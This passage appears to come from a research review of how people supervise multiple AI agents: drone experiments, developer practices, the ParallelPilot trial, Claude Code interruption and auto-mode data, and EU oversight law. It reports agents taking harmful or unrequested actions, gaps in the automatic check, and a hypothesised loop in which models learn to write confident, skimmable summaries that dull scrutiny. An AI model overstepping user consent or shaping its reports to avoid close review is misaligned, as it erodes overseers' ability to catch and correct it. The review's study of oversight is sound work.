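In each five-minute mission, participants identified targets the drone found, gave the ground vehicle instructions when it stopped, and answered radio messages. They also had to press a key whenever an icon on their map moved. In a first experiment, 16 people noticed 35 per cent of these movements while working with the drone. When an icon moved just as the ground vehicle stopped and its status bar flashed, they noticed only 13 per cent. An alert from one agent may likewise cause a supervisor to miss a change made by another.

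In the main experiment, 16 people did the missions under three conditions. In the first, they worked without help. In the second, software took over identifying targets halfway through. In the third, the adaptive condition, the software took over at the halfway point only if the participant had noticed fewer than half of the icon movements by then. The first two rows of the table cover the second half of the missions.

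| | No help | Help every time | Adaptive help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Icon movements noticed | 22.6% | 42.9% | 57.8% |
| Awareness questions answered correctly | 29.7% | 58.2% | 65.6% |
| Workload rating (0 to 100) | 42.5 | 32.5 | 23.8 |

Taking one task away clearly helped people keep track of the rest. The evidence for adapting the help to each person is weaker, since the adaptive group's advantage on the awareness questions was not statistically significant. This may be because the second half of each mission had only two questions.

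The figures for icon movements are also puzzling, because tailoring the help to each person can't easily explain a 15-point difference between two conditions that were nearly identical in practice. Participants did so poorly in the first half that the adaptive software took over in 60 of the 64 missions. In those 60, they got the same help at the same moment as in the condition where it always came on. Parasuraman and colleagues got the same statistical results when they left out the people who hadn't needed help.

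Software could also monitor the supervisor's body for signs of overload. In *A Cyber-Physical-Human System for One-to-Many UAS Operations*, Planke, Lim and colleagues (2020) recorded the brain activity and eye movements of five aerospace students as they used several drones to search for wildfires, in a mission that got harder over 30 minutes. The two measures combined had an average correlation of 0.73 with an index of task performance. That is promising for such a complex task, but the sample was very small, and a supervisor can be calm and still not know what one of her agents has changed.

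### How developers keep several agents apart

Some programmers already run several agents at once as a routine part of their work. In June 2026, Long and colleagues interviewed 14 developers who regularly did so, mostly researchers and research interns at one company. On average, they spent 45 per cent of their coding time with several agents, 49 per cent with one and 6 per cent with none. They most commonly ran three at once. They usually started another agent to fill the time they would otherwise spend waiting for the first.

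All 14 found it an effort to coordinate and monitor the agents. Long and colleagues grouped their ways of coping into five practices, whose initials spell PILOT:

- **Planning.** Developers divided a large goal into small tasks, gathered the files and requirements each agent would need, and often chose one main task to watch closely.
- **Isolating.** Eleven of them split the work so that agents would not touch each other's output. One who had let agents overlap spent longer reconciling the differences than doing the tasks in sequence would have taken.
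- **Logging.** Seven kept written records of decisions and results, because they could not remember what they had asked each agent to do.
- **Observing.** Ten arranged their screens so that they could see every agent at a glance.
- **Triaging.** They decided which agent needed them first. The usual prompts were a finished task, a question, an error or an unexpected delay.

Keeping agents' tasks separate may matter more than the number of agents. One developer delegated work to as many as 20 at a time, but gave each a small, separate problem. Planning and separating the tasks also makes them easier to revise later, because a change to one is less likely to affect the others.

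The prompts for triage have a serious gap, because an agent that is busy carrying out the wrong instruction produces none of the four signals. Developers often missed questions and errors, but in those cases they at least had something to notice.

### The ParallelPilot trial

The dashboard that gave developers a clearer sense of overall progress is part of ParallelPilot, which Long and colleagues built to support all five practices. Before the agents start, the software analyses the tasks and draws a plan. In the paper's example, a developer wants one agent to split a list of support tickets into pages and another to add a way for users to export the list. ParallelPilot finds that both agents would edit the same file and recommends doing the tasks one after the other. It also warns that a set of tests depends on how another agent handles failed connections.

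While the agents work, ParallelPilot keeps a full record, a medium-length account and a brief summary of each agent's session. Its dashboard sorts the tasks into done, running and next. A card turns yellow and blinks when an agent has a question, and the developer clicks through to that agent's window to answer it.

In the August 2026 trial, the 16 participants worked on one small web application with ParallelPilot and another without it. Without ParallelPilot they could still open several sessions of GitHub Copilot and ask it for a plan. Of the six tasks in each application, two required changes to the same file, two had to be done in order because one depended on the other, and two were independent.

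| | Without ParallelPilot | With ParallelPilot |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed, out of 6 | 4.19 | 5.69 |
| Tasks completed per minute | 0.272 | 0.445 |
| Most agents in use at once | 2.31 | 3.25 |
| *Ratings from 1 to 7* | | |
| Understood how tasks depended on each other | 3.44 | 5.50 |
| Noticed when agents finished or needed help | 3.63 | 6.19 |
| Felt they were switching context, not progressing | 3.81 | 2.25 |
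| Knew what each agent was working on | 4.00 | 5.06 |
| Felt in control | 3.94 | 4.31 |
| Felt their interventions redirected the agent | 3.94 | 4.13 |
| Felt confident steering | 3.69 | 3.81 |

Participants completed tasks 63 per cent faster with ParallelPilot, and 14 of the 16 finished all six, compared with 8 without it. The true gain in speed may be larger, because people who finished early had nothing left to do. But participants did not have to review the code or merge the agents' work, which is when people tend to find conflicts between agents.

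The last three ratings barely moved, and none of the changes was statistically significant. With 16 people, the trial could have missed a modest improvement. The tasks also came with written requirements, so participants probably had more reason to answer questions and correct mistakes than to change an agent's goal. Even so, the other ratings rose noticeably more. The rating for knowing what each agent was working on rose by one point, much less than the rating for noticing when agents needed help, and that one-point increase fell just short of significance after Long and colleagues adjusted for the number of comparisons.

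ParallelPilot combines a planner, a logger and a dashboard, so the trial cannot show which of them made people faster. Much of the gain may have come from the planner. Of the eight participants who used ParallelPilot first, six later asked Copilot about shared files and the order of tasks when they worked without ParallelPilot. A developer may therefore get some of the benefit just by asking those questions before starting.

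### Knowing when to step in but not how

A blinking card on the dashboard helps a developer find the agent that needs attention more quickly. To redirect that agent well, she still has to work out what it has changed, whether its approach is sound and which other agents have relied on its work. When Long and colleagues asked participants which setup made the agents' output easier to verify, nine saw no difference, four chose ParallelPilot and three chose working without it.

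With better displays, the drone operators could spot a fault in seconds, but they still needed many minutes to find its cause. Mitchell and colleagues also describe a study by Emilie Roth and colleagues in which operators could follow the plans that software made for a group of vehicles, but didn't understand the reasons for them and couldn't predict what would happen if they changed one.

A progress display may discourage supervisors from looking more closely at what their agents are doing. One participant described "a tendency to just keep going forward" with ParallelPilot and asked the agents fewer follow-up questions. An agent marked "running" seems to need nothing, so a busy supervisor moves on to the one marked yellow. This makes sense if her goal is to keep every agent occupied, but it leaves her less prepared to redirect any of them.

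Long and colleagues recommend giving developers a quick way to get from each summary to the code, decisions and evidence behind it. They also suggest varying the amount of detail with the task, since a change to a database's structure deserves a closer look than a punctuation fix.

A plan that records dependencies could also show which agents a change affects once they are running. In the paper's example, suppose the developer changes how many times a program should retry a failed connection. ParallelPilot already records that the tests depend on this number, so it could name the agent writing them and offer to pause that agent until she decides what to do. For the email campaign, the same kind of record would link the discount to the emails, the checkout, the banner and the replies to customers. Long and colleagues did not test such a feature. It would catch only the dependencies that the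 planner had found, but the manager would at least have a list of agents to check before sending her first message.

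## How often people intervene, and whether they should do so less

A manager with four agents has no time to approve every action, so she has to decide how often to step in. Researchers now have detailed records of how often people do this, mostly from programmers, but they can't tell from these records alone how often people should step in.

### What Claude Code users do

The best-known figures come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). When the company collected the data, in late 2025 and early 2026, Claude Code asked for permission before each action by default, but users could turn on automatic approval. People with fewer than 50 previous sessions used full automatic approval in about 20 per cent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40 per cent.

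Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for people with around 10 sessions. Anthropic thinks users change strategy as they gain experience. New users check each action beforehand and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong.

The company had Claude sort a sample of 500,000 interruptions by their apparent reason. The commonest reasons were:

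- to supply missing technical context or a correction (32 per cent);
- because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much (17 per cent);
- because the user had enough help to continue alone (7 per cent);
- because the user wanted to take the next step personally, such as testing the result (7 per cent);
- to change the requirements mid-task (5 per cent).

If people interrupt 5 to 9 per cent of turns, and 5 per cent of those interruptions change the requirements, then people interrupt to change the requirements about once every 220 to 400 turns. This estimate probably misses changes that people sent as steering messages or saved for the next turn.

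Claude also stopped on its own, most often to offer a choice between approaches (35 per cent of its stops). Another 13 per cent of its stops were to clarify a vague or incomplete request. It asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. The software company Cosmic, which summarised the study on its blog, reports that on the most complex tasks Claude asked for clarification in 16.4 per cent of turns, while people interrupted in 7.1 per cent.

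### What an interruption rate leaves out

These figures measure what people did, not whether they were right to do it. Suppose two users each interrupt nine turns in a hundred, but one stops nine mistakes while the other stops nine turns that were going well and misses nine mistakes. To tell these users apart, a researcher would have to judge independently when the agent needed correcting, which Anthropic did not do.

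The rise with experience has other possible explanations too. Experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input, and the original default settings pushed beginners towards approving each action. The size of the rise is also open to interpretation. A change from 5 to 9 per cent is an increase of four percentage points, or 80 per cent in relative terms. The news site The Decoder concluded that experienced users do not intervene much more often.

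Among Anthropic staff, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Better models could explain both changes, so the figures don't show that intervening less often improved the work.

### Interruptions and pushback in SWE-chat

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) studied sessions that programmers had chosen to make public. The programmers used Entire, a tool that saves a record of each session alongside the code it produced. The dataset's first release, in April 2026, contained almost 6,000 sessions from more than 200 projects.

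In the Claude Code sessions, users interrupted the agent in 5 per cent of turns and pushed back after it had finished in another 39 per cent. The paper combines corrections, rejections ("undo that") and reports that something doesn't work into a single pushback rate. In the September version, which has almost 18,000 sessions, the rates are 4.5 per cent for interruptions and 45.7 per cent for pushback.

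The session logs record interruptions, but identifying pushback takes judgement. Baumann and colleagues used a small language model, Qwen3.5-9B, to classify each message based on its text and the conversation before it. Two of the researchers had first labelled 90 messages independently and agreed on 80. When they tested the model on 100 messages with agreed labels, it chose the right category for 67 and correctly separated pushback from ordinary messages in 79. With errors in about one message in five, the estimated rate of pushback could be well above or below the true rate, and the researchers warn against taking such labels at face value.

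The definition of a correction includes both telling the agent that it changed the wrong file and changing one's mind about what to build. A high rate of pushback therefore doesn't mean that the agent made a mistake each time.

A label for whole sessions comes closer to measuring changes of goal. The April release labels a user a "mind changer" if they mainly changed what the agent should build rather than how. This label applied to 5 per cent of sessions where the agent wrote nearly all the code and 10 per cent of the others. These figures are rough as well, because the model's labels matched people's in only 69 of 100 sessions, but they fit Anthropic's finding that few interruptions are meant to change the requirements.

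The two studies differ on how often the agent asks questions. In the April release of SWE-chat, Claude Code asked for clarification in only 1.4 per cent of turns, and Baumann and colleagues were surprised that it stopped to ask so much less often than in Anthropic's data. Their sample consists of volunteers who adopted a new tool early, and about 16 per cent of the sessions in the September version come from the tool's own developers. The sample also leaves out some failures, because Entire does not publish a session if the user abandons all of the agent's work.

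### Replacing approvals with an automatic check

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) argues for asking people less. From 14 August 2026, new sessions on several plans began in auto mode, in which software checks the agent's actions and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. In a 22 October update, the company said it would extend this default to most Claude apps.

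Anthropic argues that manual approval had become a habit, since users approved 97 per cent of permission prompts. Approving prompts without paying attention to them is called approval fatigue. The percentage alone is weak evidence of it. If ten commands in a thousand are dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99 per cent of all commands, which is close to the 100 per cent approved by someone who never reads the prompts.

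A better test is to show people a command that they ought to refuse. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research firm for what they knew to be an evaluation, without telling them which behaviour it measured. Partway through a coding session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. (Approving it did no harm, because the command never ran.) The company then gave the same commands to auto mode. The published totals imply these results:

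| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught 13.6 per cent of the dangerous commands, while auto mode caught 89 per cent. Testers did worse in longer sessions, blocking about 17 per cent early on and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

The company that sells the product ran this comparison and had reason to want the result. The testers were also working in an artificial environment, where a mistake would not harm them, so they may have been less careful than people are with their own files. The comparison counts only missed dangers, so software that blocked every command would have scored 100 per cent.

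Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an earlier account of the system, reports that the check wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of 10,000 actions from employees' work and missed 17 per cent of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses the developers examined, the check identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as having the user's consent. The developers say the check cannot replace careful human review where the stakes are high.

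Anthropic also compared manual-approval and auto-mode sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety software had flagged for review. A model classified 6.3 per cent of the manual-approval sessions as containing a seriously harmful action the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent of the auto-mode sessions. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The comparison also excluded sessions the software didn't flag.

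### What the check cannot know

The testers had to recognise a dangerous command, but a supervisor who changes her goal has to stop an agent that is doing what she asked. When the manager of the email campaign learned that her margin was thinner than she had thought, every email offering 20 per cent off still matched her last instruction. An automatic check would have had no basis for blocking them, because she had not yet stated her new goal.

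The check may not help much after she types the correction either. According to Anthropic, it reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not their results, so it wouldn't detect that a website had rejected a new price. It also skips edits to files inside the project folder, so it wouldn't inspect an outdated email template there. Its rules cover actions such as deleting data or sending secrets to outsiders, not emailing someone the wrong discount.

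Approval prompts have the side effect of making the agent wait for an answer, and auto mode removes that wait. Suppose the email agent had needed permission for each batch of 50. After the manager looked at the log at minute 8, the agent would have stopped and waited. When she returned at minute 28, she would have correctly believed that 100 emails had gone out. The prompts would have kept her knowledge up to date even if she never read them carefully, but the agent would have done nothing for 20 minutes.

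Whether fewer prompts help therefore depends partly on what supervisors do with the freed time. In Parasuraman and colleagues' experiment, people noticed more on their maps when software took over another task. Those people stayed at the controls, but many of the agent users Pu and colleagues interviewed turned to other work or their phones during a run. Anthropic counted blocked commands and harmful actions but didn't measure what users knew about the agent's progress, so its results can't show whether auto mode frees users' attention or makes them more disengaged.

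### Does supervising agents make people worse at it?

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell and colleagues argue that the design of current agents wears down the people who supervise them. Frequent prompts lead to approval fatigue, and long use of automation erodes the skills that a person needs to spot a mistake. They also describe how the problem could feed on itself:

1. A tired supervisor approves a plan because it reads well.
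2. The developer treats the approval as a sign of success and uses it to train the next model.
3. The model learns to write confident summaries that are easy to skim.
4. Supervisors look even less closely.

The paper presents this loop as a possibility and doesn't demonstrate it experimentally. The testers' decline from 17 to 5 per cent is consistent with the claim about fatigue, but it happened within single sessions, so it doesn't show a lasting loss of skill.

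Mitchell and colleagues propose many remedies. The table applies several to the email manager and lists the evidence from people working with agents.

| Remedy | What the manager would do | Evidence with agents |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate friction | Write down the discount she wants before seeing the agent's proposal | Apparently none |
| Help in regaining awareness | Read a display designed to bring her up to date | Trials of Magentic-UI and ParallelPilot, with mixed results |
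| Automatic checks before human review | Let software reject addresses that are not on the customer list | Anthropic's tests of auto mode, for dangerous commands |
| Planted errors | Review a dummy email containing a wrong price | Experiments that measured how often people miss errors, but not whether planting them improves oversight |
| Breaks and staff rotation | Hand the agent to a colleague after an hour | Apparently none |
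| Skill practice | Run an occasional campaign without the agent | Apparently none |

Research on other kinds of automation supports some of these remedies, but the paper does not test any of them. It also adds two ideas of its own: tracking whether supervisors still ask for more information when the stakes rise, and checking whether an agent's writing becomes more confident or easier to skim as its supervisor tires. Measures like these monitor employees, and Mitchell and colleagues warn that an employer could use the data to judge those employees' performance.

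They also answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the person has to authorise and follow. The evidence on adaptation is mixed. Claude Code users change how they supervise as they gain experience, but in *Looks Fine to Me* experience with agents made no detectable difference to how many silent defects people fixed.

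Mitchell and colleagues partly agree with another objection, that better explanations and records will solve the problem, but they point out that explanations can be wrong and that no display can relieve a supervisor's fatigue. This supports breaks and rotation in principle. However, rotating supervisors in the middle of an agent's task creates a problem the paper doesn't discuss, because the colleague who takes over has no memory of the work and must reconstruct it from the trace.

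Friction may also lose its effect with repetition. A prompt such as "what assumption does this approval rest on?" might make the manager think the first time, but by the fiftieth she may dismiss it as readily as a permission prompt. Such prompts would have to be rare, so the two sides disagree less than they first appear to. Mitchell and colleagues want to reserve people's attention for decisions that need human judgement, and Anthropic advises governments not to require approval of every action.

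One way to reduce interruptions is for the agent to ask for approval only before actions that nobody can undo. Anthropic estimated that these made up 0.8 per cent of nearly a million tool calls by its business customers' agents, so a supervisor would see about eight requests per thousand actions. But programming dominates the sample, and people can reverse most changes to code. The email manager would gain little, because Anthropic gives sending an email to a customer as an example of an irreversible action.

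### Questions from the agent and agreed review points

An agent that asks good questions could spare its supervisor from watching for gaps in her instructions. It might ask whether customers who bought something yesterday should also get the discount. Anthropic trains Claude to ask when a task is ambiguous, though it admits that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions. But an agent asks when it is uncertain, and the manager's original instruction was clear. Neither the agent nor the automatic check could detect that she had changed her mind.

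Before the campaign starts, the manager could tell the agent to stop after 300 emails, report what it has done and wait for her. The agent would stop at this agreed review point whether or not it was uncertain. The table compares this with approving every batch and with having no planned stops. The comparison assumes that she returns at minute 28, sends her correction a minute later and answers any later prompts at once.

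| Arrangement | Emails with the old offer | Minute the campaign ends |
|---|---|---|
| Approve every batch | 100 | 69 |
| One review point, after 300 emails | 300 | 53 |
| No planned stops | 400 | 48 |

The single review point takes five minutes and keeps 100 customers from getting the old offer. It also gives the manager an accurate count when she returns, although she should still check the figure with the email service. An earlier stop would have prevented more of the old emails and preserved more of her margin, but the agent would have waited longer. She has to choose the review point before she knows whether she will change her mind.

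People seem to engage more with plans than with single actions. Anthropic reports that users rejected 39 per cent of the plans Claude presented, compared with 3 per cent of permission prompts. In SWE-chat, agents' requests to begin work after planning made up about 0.1 per cent of tool calls but came immediately before 14.7 per cent of interruptions. Rejecting a plan isn't always right, but at that stage the agent has usually changed nothing that needs repair.

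The division of labour between people and agents may explain the difference. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) reports that, in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, people made around 70 per cent of the decisions about what to do but only 20 per cent of those about how to do it. Permission prompts cover details that people have mostly delegated, such as whether to run a particular command. A review point can cover the goal, which people still decide, with a question such as "300 emails sent at 20 per cent off. Is that still the offer you want?"

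No experiment on redirecting agents appears to have compared agreed review points with permission prompts or free steering. If there were too many review points, supervisors might start approving those by habit too.

### What European law will require

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act covers human oversight of high-risk AI systems. According to Mitchell and colleagues' summary, overseers must be able to watch for anomalies, interpret the system's output and remain alert to their own tendency to rely on it too much. They must also be able to intervene and to disregard, override or reverse what the system produces. These requirements do not specify how many actions an overseer must approve.

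High-risk uses include recruitment, education and access to essential services, so the rules would probably cover an agent that screens job applicants but not one that raises the price of kettles.

The oversight duties were due to apply to such uses from 2 August 2026. *Digital Omnibus on AI* explains that an amending law, which took effect on 27 July, delayed the high-risk rules by 16 months for these uses and by 12 months for AI built into regulated products. Holistic AI's *The EU AI Act's deadline moved to 2027. Yours didn't* lists human oversight among the postponed duties. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) confirms the new dates, which are 2 December 2027 for these uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices and lifts.

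Mitchell and colleagues object that rules of this kind give little indication of whether a person can realistically follow them at each decision. A recruiter may have a button that overrides the agent's rejection of an applicant, but she can use it well only if she knows that the agent has rejected someone and why.
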